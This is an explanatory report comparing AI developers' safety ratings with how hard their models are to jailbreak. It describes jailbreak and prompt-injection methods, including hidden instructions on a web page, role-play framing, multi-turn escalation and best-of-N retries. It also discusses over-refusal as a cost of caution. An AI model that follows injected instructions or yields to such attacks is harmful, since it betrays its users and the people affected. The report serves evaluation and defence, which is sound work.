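# Do safety-focused AI developers build models that are harder to jailbreak?

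## What are jailbreaks and prompt injections, and why might a developer's practices matter?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such models power chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. In a related attack, called a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes.

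Developers differ in how much they do about these and other risks. Some test their models at length before release, publish policies on dangerous capabilities and let outsiders check their work, while others do less or disclose less. It is reasonable to expect the more careful developers to have models that are harder to jailbreak. But refusal is a learned behavior with particular weaknesses, and much of what gives a developer a reputation for safety has little to do with those weaknesses.

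### How a model learns to refuse

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one of the likelier ones. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, fits those probabilities to an enormous collection of text. The model learns chemistry as readily as poetry during this stage, but it doesn't learn to withhold what it knows about either.

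Developers train the model to refuse afterwards, usually by two methods, according to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of needless refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on sample conversations in which harmful requests are refused, so that it becomes more likely to refuse such requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate well more likely. Nearly all developers of leading models also use adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that work and train the model to handle them properly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. This method always lags behind attackers, because they keep finding new failures and developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it.

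All this training changes how likely the model is to refuse a request, but it does not give the model a rule to look up. The model may therefore refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it is the main drawback of making a model more cautious. The model may also answer a harmful request it should refuse, which is how a jailbreak succeeds.

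Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the standard account of why it falls short. They proposed two causes:

- Competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can write a request in which refusing would mean breaking an otherwise innocent instruction, so that the first two aims pull against the third.
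- Mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual format, a code or a rare language without having learned to refuse requests that arrive in that form.

To test the idea, the researchers built attacks of both kinds and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the strongest models of spring 2023. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 that came from the two companies' own safety testing. Some of the attacks imposed style rules that left little room for a refusal. When the researchers reversed those rules, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers, which supports the first explanation in particular. The percentages are out of date, since many current models resist most of the older techniques, but the explanation is still useful. *Generalization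 Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies it to combined attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one by one can still work together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

Another weakness is what *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls "shallow safety alignment", in which training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Such a model has mostly learned to begin with an apology. If anything makes it begin differently, the rest of the answer tends to follow as though the model had never had safety training.

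How deeply refusal is built into a model depends partly on choices that developers make. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three small models with three different methods and examined how each computed its refusals. The internal workings differed by method, and the training data alone did not explain the differences. No method achieved all three of the researchers' goals: refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits could correct. The models had eight or nine billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the result is a reason to expect that training choices matter in those larger models, but it does not measure how much.

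### Who attacks whom

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both exploit a model through the text it reads, and people often confuse them. The programmer and writer Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. The simplest way to tell them apart is by who the attacker is.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user. Suppose a developer has trained its chatbot not to write insulting verse about private individuals. A user asks for a rude limerick about a neighbour, and the chatbot declines. The user then asks for a comedy scene in which a character recites such a limerick, and the chatbot writes it. The harm falls on the neighbour, not the user.

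In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to compare the restaurants near her hotel. One restaurant's website includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to rank it first. The assistant follows the instruction, but she never sees it and has no reason to doubt the ranking. The same trick can do more damage when the assistant can send email or open files. Researchers have shown that hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the user clicking on anything.

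*SoK*, a survey of these attacks (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), describes the mechanism. A model in an application receives three things in one stream of text: the application's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as web pages, documents or the output of other programs. It should obey the first two and treat the data only as information. Models do not reliably separate the instructions from the data, so they can follow a sentence in the data as if it were a command. The hidden line on the restaurant's page is an example of this "indirect" prompt injection. The survey also includes "direct" prompt injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking and in which a user types something that overrides the application's instructions. According to the survey, the main standards bodies classify these attacks differently and agree on little beyond the split between direct and indirect.

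The difference matters in any comparison of developers, because resisting each kind of attack takes a different skill. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful. The restaurant's instruction is harmless in itself, so to resist a prompt injection like that one, the model has to recognise that it shouldn't take orders from a web page.

Jailbreaks also differ in how many requests they work on. Some produce one bad answer to one question, while a universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk on testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly through a long harmful project. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as universal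 if it succeeds on more than 75% of attempts in at least one domain.

This distinction can have serious consequences. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. The company understood that the order was prompted by a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, called this "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the government's report, thought the model had simply helped to repair faulty code, which is what defenders need from it. The event was a national security matter, a small gap or no jailbreak at all, depending on who defined the term. The models later returned to service.

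### The model and the product around it

People who chat with Claude or Gemini are using a product, and the model is only one part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones. Learned refusal is a model-level safeguard, so it is present wherever the model is used. System-level safeguards are built around the model. The most important are classifiers, which are separate models or probes that flag harmful requests or answers. Developers can add, tighten or remove classifiers without retraining the main model.

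Anthropic's current top models, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields must apply to use Mythos. When Anthropic introduced this arrangement with Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that classifiers would pass requests on sensitive subjects to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company admitted that some of the requests the classifiers caught were harmless. A tester who reports on "Claude" without naming the product could therefore be describing either of two very different levels of protection.

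Anthropic's figures from 2025 show how often its models withstood prompt injections while operating a computer, and Willison reproduced the results. Claude Opus 4 stopped 71% of attacks on its own and 89% with extra safeguards, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped 74% and 88%. The differences between the two models are too small to rank them, but adding safeguards made a much larger difference for both.

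The safeguards an attacker faces depend on how the model is released. In a closed release, the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and lets people use the model only through a service the developer controls. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run the model without the developer's classifiers, and retrain it to stop refusing.

### Why a developer's effort might show

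A developer's practices might matter because making a model more capable may not make it harder to jailbreak. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a larger model would still have competing objectives, and would understand more unusual inputs that its safety training had never covered.

Davies offers evidence from two years of attacking models. In a competition his team ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Other comparisons showed much larger differences. One model resisted attack for about ten minutes, while another, released six months later, resisted for more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Davies attributes the improvement to targeted investment in classifiers and extra training for robustness.

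Attacker's time is a rough measure, as he says himself, and the first of those two models was jailbroken with an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes partly reflect other people's work. Comparing different requests to a single model gives better evidence. The team took about five hours to get one model to answer the kind of biological misuse requests its developer had set out to block, and about ten minutes to get it to answer other harmful requests. Differences in intelligence can't explain that gap, because the model was the same. The most likely explanation is that the developer had focused its effort on biology, though biological safeguards may also be harder to break for other reasons.

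The effort needed to jailbreak a model also seems to vary by company. Davies's team took between 30 minutes and five hours to break the latest models from different providers, and in July 2026 Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Still, Davies's team had broken every model it tried. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Jailbreak resistance is therefore a matter of degree, and claims about it need a stated measure and stated attacks to be meaningful.

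Work on safeguards is only one part of what people mean when they call a developer safety-focused. Safety practices also include testing for dangerous abilities, governance, disclosure and a published safety framework, which sets out the dangers the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Some of these practices could indirectly make models more resistant to attack. For example, a framework may commit a company to strong safeguards once tests show that its model could help make a biological weapon, and that commitment can help engineers get the time and money to build them. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether companies keep such promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few external assessments of compliance and no standard audits.

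### Three questions in one

Asking whether safety-focused developers build models that are harder to jailbreak can mean any of these:

- Do developers with high safety ratings have more resistant models?
- Do particular practices cause resistance?
- Does a resistant model show that its developer is careful?

A developer with better safety ratings can have a chatbot that is easier to jailbreak. Suppose a developer called Alder publishes a detailed safety framework, brings in outside testers and protects whistleblowers, and gets excellent ratings. Its chatbot relies on learned refusal alone, and a skilled team finds a universal jailbreak in half an hour. Another developer, Birch, publishes almost nothing and gets poor ratings, but it added classifiers to its chatbot because a bank that wanted to use it insisted on them. The same team needs ten hours to find one there. When Birch turns the classifiers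 off for a trial, the time drops to 20 minutes.

Here the better-rated developer has the model that is easier to jailbreak. A developer's practices still affect resistance, since only the classifiers changed between the ten-hour and 20-minute results. Birch's good result is poor evidence that the company is careful about safety, because it was trying to win a contract and has never checked whether its model could help somebody make a weapon.

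With 20 more developers in the comparison, high ratings and high resistance might well go together. That could be only because rich companies can afford both policy staff and security engineers. If so, copying Alder's framework would not make a poor company's chatbot harder to jailbreak. A developer could also achieve the highest resistance by training its chatbot to refuse almost everything, and jailbreak tests would not show that the chatbot was useless.

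## How are developers' safety practices judged, and how far can their own reports be trusted?

Alder and Birch are imaginary, but real developers are rated by a handful of outside groups that read and grade what the companies publish. The broadest of these ratings is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition since November 2024. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, and three companies failed.

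### How the index works

The institute began with 37 fairly specific indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its models, and sorted them into six domains. It then chose nine companies based on their rank on the Arena leaderboard of AI models on 11 April 2026, their continued investment in leading models, and regional spread. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

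Staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. They used system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with a model), research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news coverage, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then gave the companies a letter grade, from A to F, in the domains they knew well. A written scale defined each grade. In risk assessment, for instance, an A requires state-of-the-art testing with independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers could decide how much each one mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on) and averaged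 them to get a company's score in each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
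| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small gaps between these scores mean little. If one of seven reviewers had given Alibaba Cloud a D+ instead of a D in a single domain, its overall score would have risen by about 0.01, matching Z.ai's. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

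The broad order is steadier. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already held the first three places, with scores of 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. Over the following year, xAI's score changed the most, falling from 1.23 to 0.65, while Meta's rose from 1.06 to 1.32.

### Practices and outcomes

Five of the six domains are about what a company does, publishes or promises. Risk Assessment covers testing for dangerous abilities and whether independent experts can check that testing. Safety Frameworks covers published policies on such dangers. Existential Safety covers plans and research for keeping control of future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Information Sharing covers disclosure and lobbying.

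Very little of this assessment concerns jailbreaks. The most relevant indicator is probably bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report flaws. When the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, Anthropic was paying up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. OpenAI was offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its test questions on biological risks. xAI's bounty program excluded the behaviour of its models, and the institute found no public program at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Bug bounties are only one of 37 indicators, so a company could start a generous program with almost no change in its overall score.

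The institute uses the remaining domain, Current Harms, to record outcomes. Four of its nine indicators are sets of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers run on many models. Two of the sets include attacks, with results collected in May 2026:

- HarmBench, part of a Stanford suite called HELM Safety, tests jailbreak resistance, and 1 is the best possible score. GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max preview scored 0.99, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.94, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 0.47.
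- Agent Red Teaming, from the Center for AI Safety, measures how well a model resists malicious requests and prompt injections when it works as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. Lower is better. GPT-5.5 scored 41.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.5, while Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3 all scored 90 or more.

The Current Harms grade is still a poor guide to jailbreak resistance, because the other five indicators cover matters such as watermarks, privacy, military contracts and serious incidents. xAI's Grok 4.3 did slightly better on HarmBench than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.91 against 0.87), but xAI got an F for Current Harms and Google DeepMind got a C. Reviewers explained the F by citing reports that Grok had produced large numbers of sexual images of children and that people had used it to undress others in photographs. Alibaba Cloud tied for the best HarmBench score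 and got a C-.

Even the benchmark averages need careful reading. Gemini's HELM Safety average of 0.87 is correct only if it leaves out the model's score of zero on a test of social bias, while Mistral's average includes its 0.14 on the same test.

Comparisons between the index and other jailbreak tests should exclude the Current Harms domain, because its scores also draw on jailbreak tests. Including it would put similar tests on both sides and guarantee some agreement. The index's evidence is also dated, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since the institute stopped collecting it in June.

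### Broken and weakened promises

Much of the index is based on companies' stated commitments, which the institute itself calls "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this judgment on one of its main findings, that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI speak about safety more reassuringly than their companies act. The evidence for this finding is mostly about business decisions and lobbying. It is a reason to distrust executives' public statements, but it doesn't show that the companies' engineers neglect safeguards.

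The pause pledges are a clearer case. Several companies had promised to stop developing or releasing a model if it came near a defined danger threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of them have since weakened or dropped that promise:

- Anthropic had committed itself to pause whatever its rivals did. Under version 3 of its framework, released in February 2026, it would only consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing.
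- OpenAI's revised framework leaves room to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently.
- Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta has also retreated from its commitments.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". This matters for jailbreaks indirectly. Rewriting a pause pledge doesn't immediately change what a chatbot refuses, but a firm pledge protects the time engineers need to build safeguards. A company that exempts itself when a rival is ahead loses that protection when the pressure to launch is greatest.

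The institute relies mainly on public information and can't independently verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation. Its reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its own safety tests. Outside experts test some models before release, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer them payment, and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish. A high grade for risk assessment therefore means that a company has described a thorough process, but it is weaker evidence that the process was thorough.

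Others have criticised the index for its point of view. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of its panel share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models like its own, whose users can add the safety controls they need. These objections are strongest for domains such as Existential Safety, where a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated will score badly however well it protects its products. eWEEK, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), judged the index more useful for comparing suppliers' governance than for ranking their products, which seems right.

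### Two narrower ratings

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only the text of companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the largest risk it is willing to accept. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm promise than for a phrase like "we may consider".

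Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. xAI scored 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so the company's third place deserves some caution. All the scores are low because the companies are measured against the practices of mature industries. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would still score only 51%.

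The part of the rating most relevant to jailbreaks is risk treatment, which includes safeguards against misuse. Anthropic scored 41% there, OpenAI 38%, Google DeepMind 27% and xAI 5%. But these scores rate how companies describe their safeguards. The researchers say their method can't detect whether a process is any good, and it can't detect whether the company follows it either. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a system card. A draft of the framework had set specific danger thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4's results on hacking tests were above those thresholds.

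The third rating, AI Lab Watch, is a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman on what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. It draws on published safety research and other evidence as well as frameworks. Stein-Perlman (2025) introduced its current form in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. When readers objected to the percentages, he defended them as much better than any existing substitute. He last updated the scorecard in September 2025, so it doesn't reflect changes since then.

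The ratings mostly agree. Five companies appear in both the institute's index and SaferAI's rating, and their order differs only in the middle, where SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind and the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch also scores Google DeepMind higher, at 20% to Meta's 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group counts. Meta's framework sets out concrete threat scenarios, while Google's uses looser wording, such as a statement that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google does better in a rating that also counts research and system cards.

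The three ratings share material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, though its own reviewers did the grading. For Existential Safety, it used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. All three ratings also depend heavily on public documents, so a company that writes good documents gains in each. Together, they are fairly strong evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI publish more and commit to more than xAI does, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's practices are better than OpenAI's.

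### Jailbreak figures in system cards

Much of what raters know about a company's testing comes from its system cards. These let a developer support its safety claims and let outsiders scrutinise its methods, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three system cards with a reporting standard. In practice, the cards often don't explain how the test results support the claims. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote in 2025 that the reasoning linking a test to a risk "is usually absent". *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique from June 2025, found the same problem in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their models often did well on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the companies usually didn't explain why such results should be reassuring.

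Until the spring of 2025, the companies mainly argued that their models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. By August, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. They now had to show that misuse was still hard, which meant relying on classifiers to block harmful answers and on security to prevent theft of the weights. When a company argues this way, its evidence on jailbreaks becomes part of the case that the model is safe to release.

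That evidence is hard to compare across companies. The typical measure, an attack success rate, depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, what attacks they used, how long they kept trying, whether the classifiers were switched on, and who or what judged the results. Each developer makes these choices for its own system card. Suppose Alder reports a rate of 2% based on single attempts, while Birch reports 18% after giving its testers ten attempts at each request and counting any success. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 18% of the time, so the two chatbots could be equally resistant.

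Self-reporting also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly. A developer that hires better attackers and gives them more time will find more jailbreaks, and will have a worse number to publish than a competitor that barely looked. Outside testers can avoid this problem by running the same tests on every model, as the security company Gray Swan does for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A developer's own figures are more useful for comparing its new model with its old one, if it used the same test for both.

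### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test each model before and after adding safety measures and report both results. This would make system cards considerably more informative. The first test shows what the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard, or who stole the weights and retrained it. The second, which should include deliberate attacks, shows how well the safeguards hold.

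Either result can mislead without the other. A model that gives no useful help with a chemical weapon may have excellent safeguards, or it may know too little chemistry. If it knows too little, the good result will not last once the developer trains a more knowledgeable successor. A worrying result from the unprotected model does not show how safe the public product is.

When the researchers looked at the companies' reports in early 2025, only OpenAI had given both kinds of result, and only for its o1 model. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and hadn't reported on the protected versions. Google had reported only on the protected Gemini 1.5, Meta had given one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests of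 R1. The models in these reports are now several generations old. The reviewers for the 2026 index noted that the leading developers now routinely test versions of their models that don't refuse.

The researchers also tried the idea on four then-current models. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions too mild to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

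| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look similar when judged by compliance alone. But o1 had far more knowledge, so a successful jailbreak would have been more useful to an attacker. OpenAI therefore needed stronger safeguards than Google to reach the same level of risk. The researchers present this comparison as a demonstration, not a formal safety assessment.

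Comparisons of jailbreak resistance also need to separate results for the model alone from results for the model with its classifiers. Anthropic's 2025 figures for prompt injection included both. A single figure for the finished product would not have shown how much the model itself contributed or which of the company's practices had worked.

Publishing everything could be risky, since a detailed account of what an unprotected model can do may interest people who want to misuse it. Bowen and colleagues propose requiring developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, with a lower minimum standard for public disclosure.

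### What three state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. With each new model, developers must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

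New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, requiring large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found missing at nearly every company. The reviewers welcomed SB 315 but warned that such laws will achieve little if companies can treat them as a formality.

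None of these duties includes a measure of jailbreak resistance. A developer could publish its framework, report its incidents and never state how often attacks on its chatbot succeed. SB 53 might still apply to jailbreaks indirectly. If a company promised in its framework that its safeguards would withstand a particular kind of attack, then released a model without those safeguards, the state could try to fine it. But companies write their own frameworks, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason to avoid precise promises.

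## How is jailbreak resistance measured, and what does a score mean?

Most published figures for jailbreak resistance are attack success rates, where lower is better. Some testers divide the number of successful attempts by all attempts, while others report the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked.

Suppose a tester attacks each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per request is 4% if the successes all fall on the same four requests, and 20% if they fall on 20 different ones. Researchers also call the rate per request the attack success rate within k attempts, where k is the number of tries at each request (here, ten). Extra tries can raise this rate but never lower it, so Alder's 2% and Birch's 18% could describe equally resistant chatbots.

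### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Let p be the chance that a single attempt works. If every attempt has the same chance and none affects another, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In November 2026, Gray Swan published per-attempt rates for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. They were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both look low, but they grow quickly with repetition:

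| Independent attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | over 99.9% |

The table shows almost no difference between the models at 200 attempts, but an attacker needs about 50 attempts for an even chance of jailbreaking GPT-6.2 Astra and only 12 for Gemini 4 Neon.

The calculation is only a guide, because real attempts are not independent and don't all have the same probability p of success. Some requests are harder to break than others. If half of a tester's requests break on 2.8% of attempts and the other half never break, the average is still 1.4%, but after 50 attempts only 38% of the requests will have broken, rather than the 51% the calculation gives. A skilled attacker also learns from each refusal, which raises the chance that the next attempt will work. Developers can lower that chance by banning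 suspicious users, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk.

The results of one of Gray Swan's public competitions were far from what the formula predicts. Participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages worked. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of working, a participant who sent the average number, more than 1,200, would almost certainly succeed. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever did, though many of the others may have given up early.

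In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) worked out how differences in difficulty between requests affect best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many random variations of a request and needs only one to work. Biroli gave each request a barrier E, so that a single attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E), and assumed that the barriers follow a bell curve across requests. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then roughly the average of exp(−N·e^(−E)) over that curve.

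Biroli fitted this model to 100 variations of each request, with 300 answers to each variation, on two small open-weight models. Biroli then checked it on 10,000 variations of each request, with one answer to each. The predicted share of unbroken requests was typically within about 25% of the actual share. The power law that earlier researchers had used was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20. This suggests that a short test can predict the outcome of a long attack, but only if testers record how much the requests differ.

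The spread of the barriers matters as well as their average. A model with a wider spread takes fewer attempts to jailbreak on its easiest requests and more on its hardest, so two models can swap places in a ranking as the number of attempts grows. The models in Biroli's study all had between three and nine billion parameters, and the attacks did not adapt to refusals, so the exact curve may not apply to leading models or skilled attackers.

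### Time and money

Attack success rates are a poor measure of resistance to universal jailbreaks. An attacker may fail for hours and then find a method that works almost every time, so the effort needed to find it matters more than the average success rate across all attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore measures how long its experts take to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), at least when comparing developers, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model with no safeguards would give.

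The time needed to jailbreak a model is an easy measure to understand, but it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. AISI's team had to invent the attack behind the seven-hour result described earlier, and it expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. Each result is also closer to a single trial than to an average, so another expert might have succeeded in the first hour by luck.

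Jailbreak resistance can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares four leading models by the cost of breaking them. This cost is easier to compare across models than days of expert work, but it usually leaves out the attacker's skill and the time spent learning.

### Choices that move a score

Even when two testers use the same measure, they can get very different results from the same model.

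Jailbreak tests may use fixed or adaptive attacks. A fixed set subjects every model to the same attacks and is easy to repeat, but it leaves out attackers who change tactics after a refusal, so a model that withstands the whole set may still be jailbroken by a patient person. FAR.AI's cost comparison used about 1,500 fixed combinations of techniques. Its head, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that passing such a test should be a minimum standard for any released model.

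Scores on fixed tests may also reflect general ability. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the networking company Cisco, cites earlier research in which scores on fixed attacks correlated strongly with models' overall capabilities, while scores on adaptive attacks correlated much less. AISI's results from human attackers fit that pattern, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A better score on a fixed test can therefore mean that a developer has built a more capable model without improving its safeguards much.

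The number of turns can matter even more. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from five companies, using 2,006 single prompts on each model and a total of 6,986 attacks in longer conversations. In a conversation, the attacker could reword a refused request, split it into parts or build up to it gradually. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates on single prompts, at 2.19% and 2.74%, but in conversations the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%.

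Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts, and the attack success rate for Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower. Extra turns give an attacker more options, so they should not make a model safer. The two tests' different requests and techniques probably explain the improvement, which would mean the increases in other models' rates don't come purely from the extra turns either. Still, the results show that a ranking based on single prompts can't replace one based on conversations.

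A score also depends on which harms testers choose to ask about. Gray Swan's success rate against Gemini 4 Neon was about twice its rate against GPT-6.2 Astra for biological weapons (6.2% and 2.9%), but about four times for chemistry. Differences between harms can be much larger when testers include less heavily defended areas, as Davies found when his team attacked a single model on biology and on other harms. AISI suggests that developers can protect some subjects more easily because people have fewer legitimate reasons to ask about them. It also found gaps within subjects, where a model answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

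A score also depends on which requests the test includes. *ClearHarm*, a set of plainly harmful requests, was created in response to the complaint that many older test sets include questions a model may reasonably answer, such as requests for medical advice or for arguments in favour of an extreme political view. If a tester counts those answers as successful attacks, a developer with permissive rules will appear to have a model that is easy to jailbreak.

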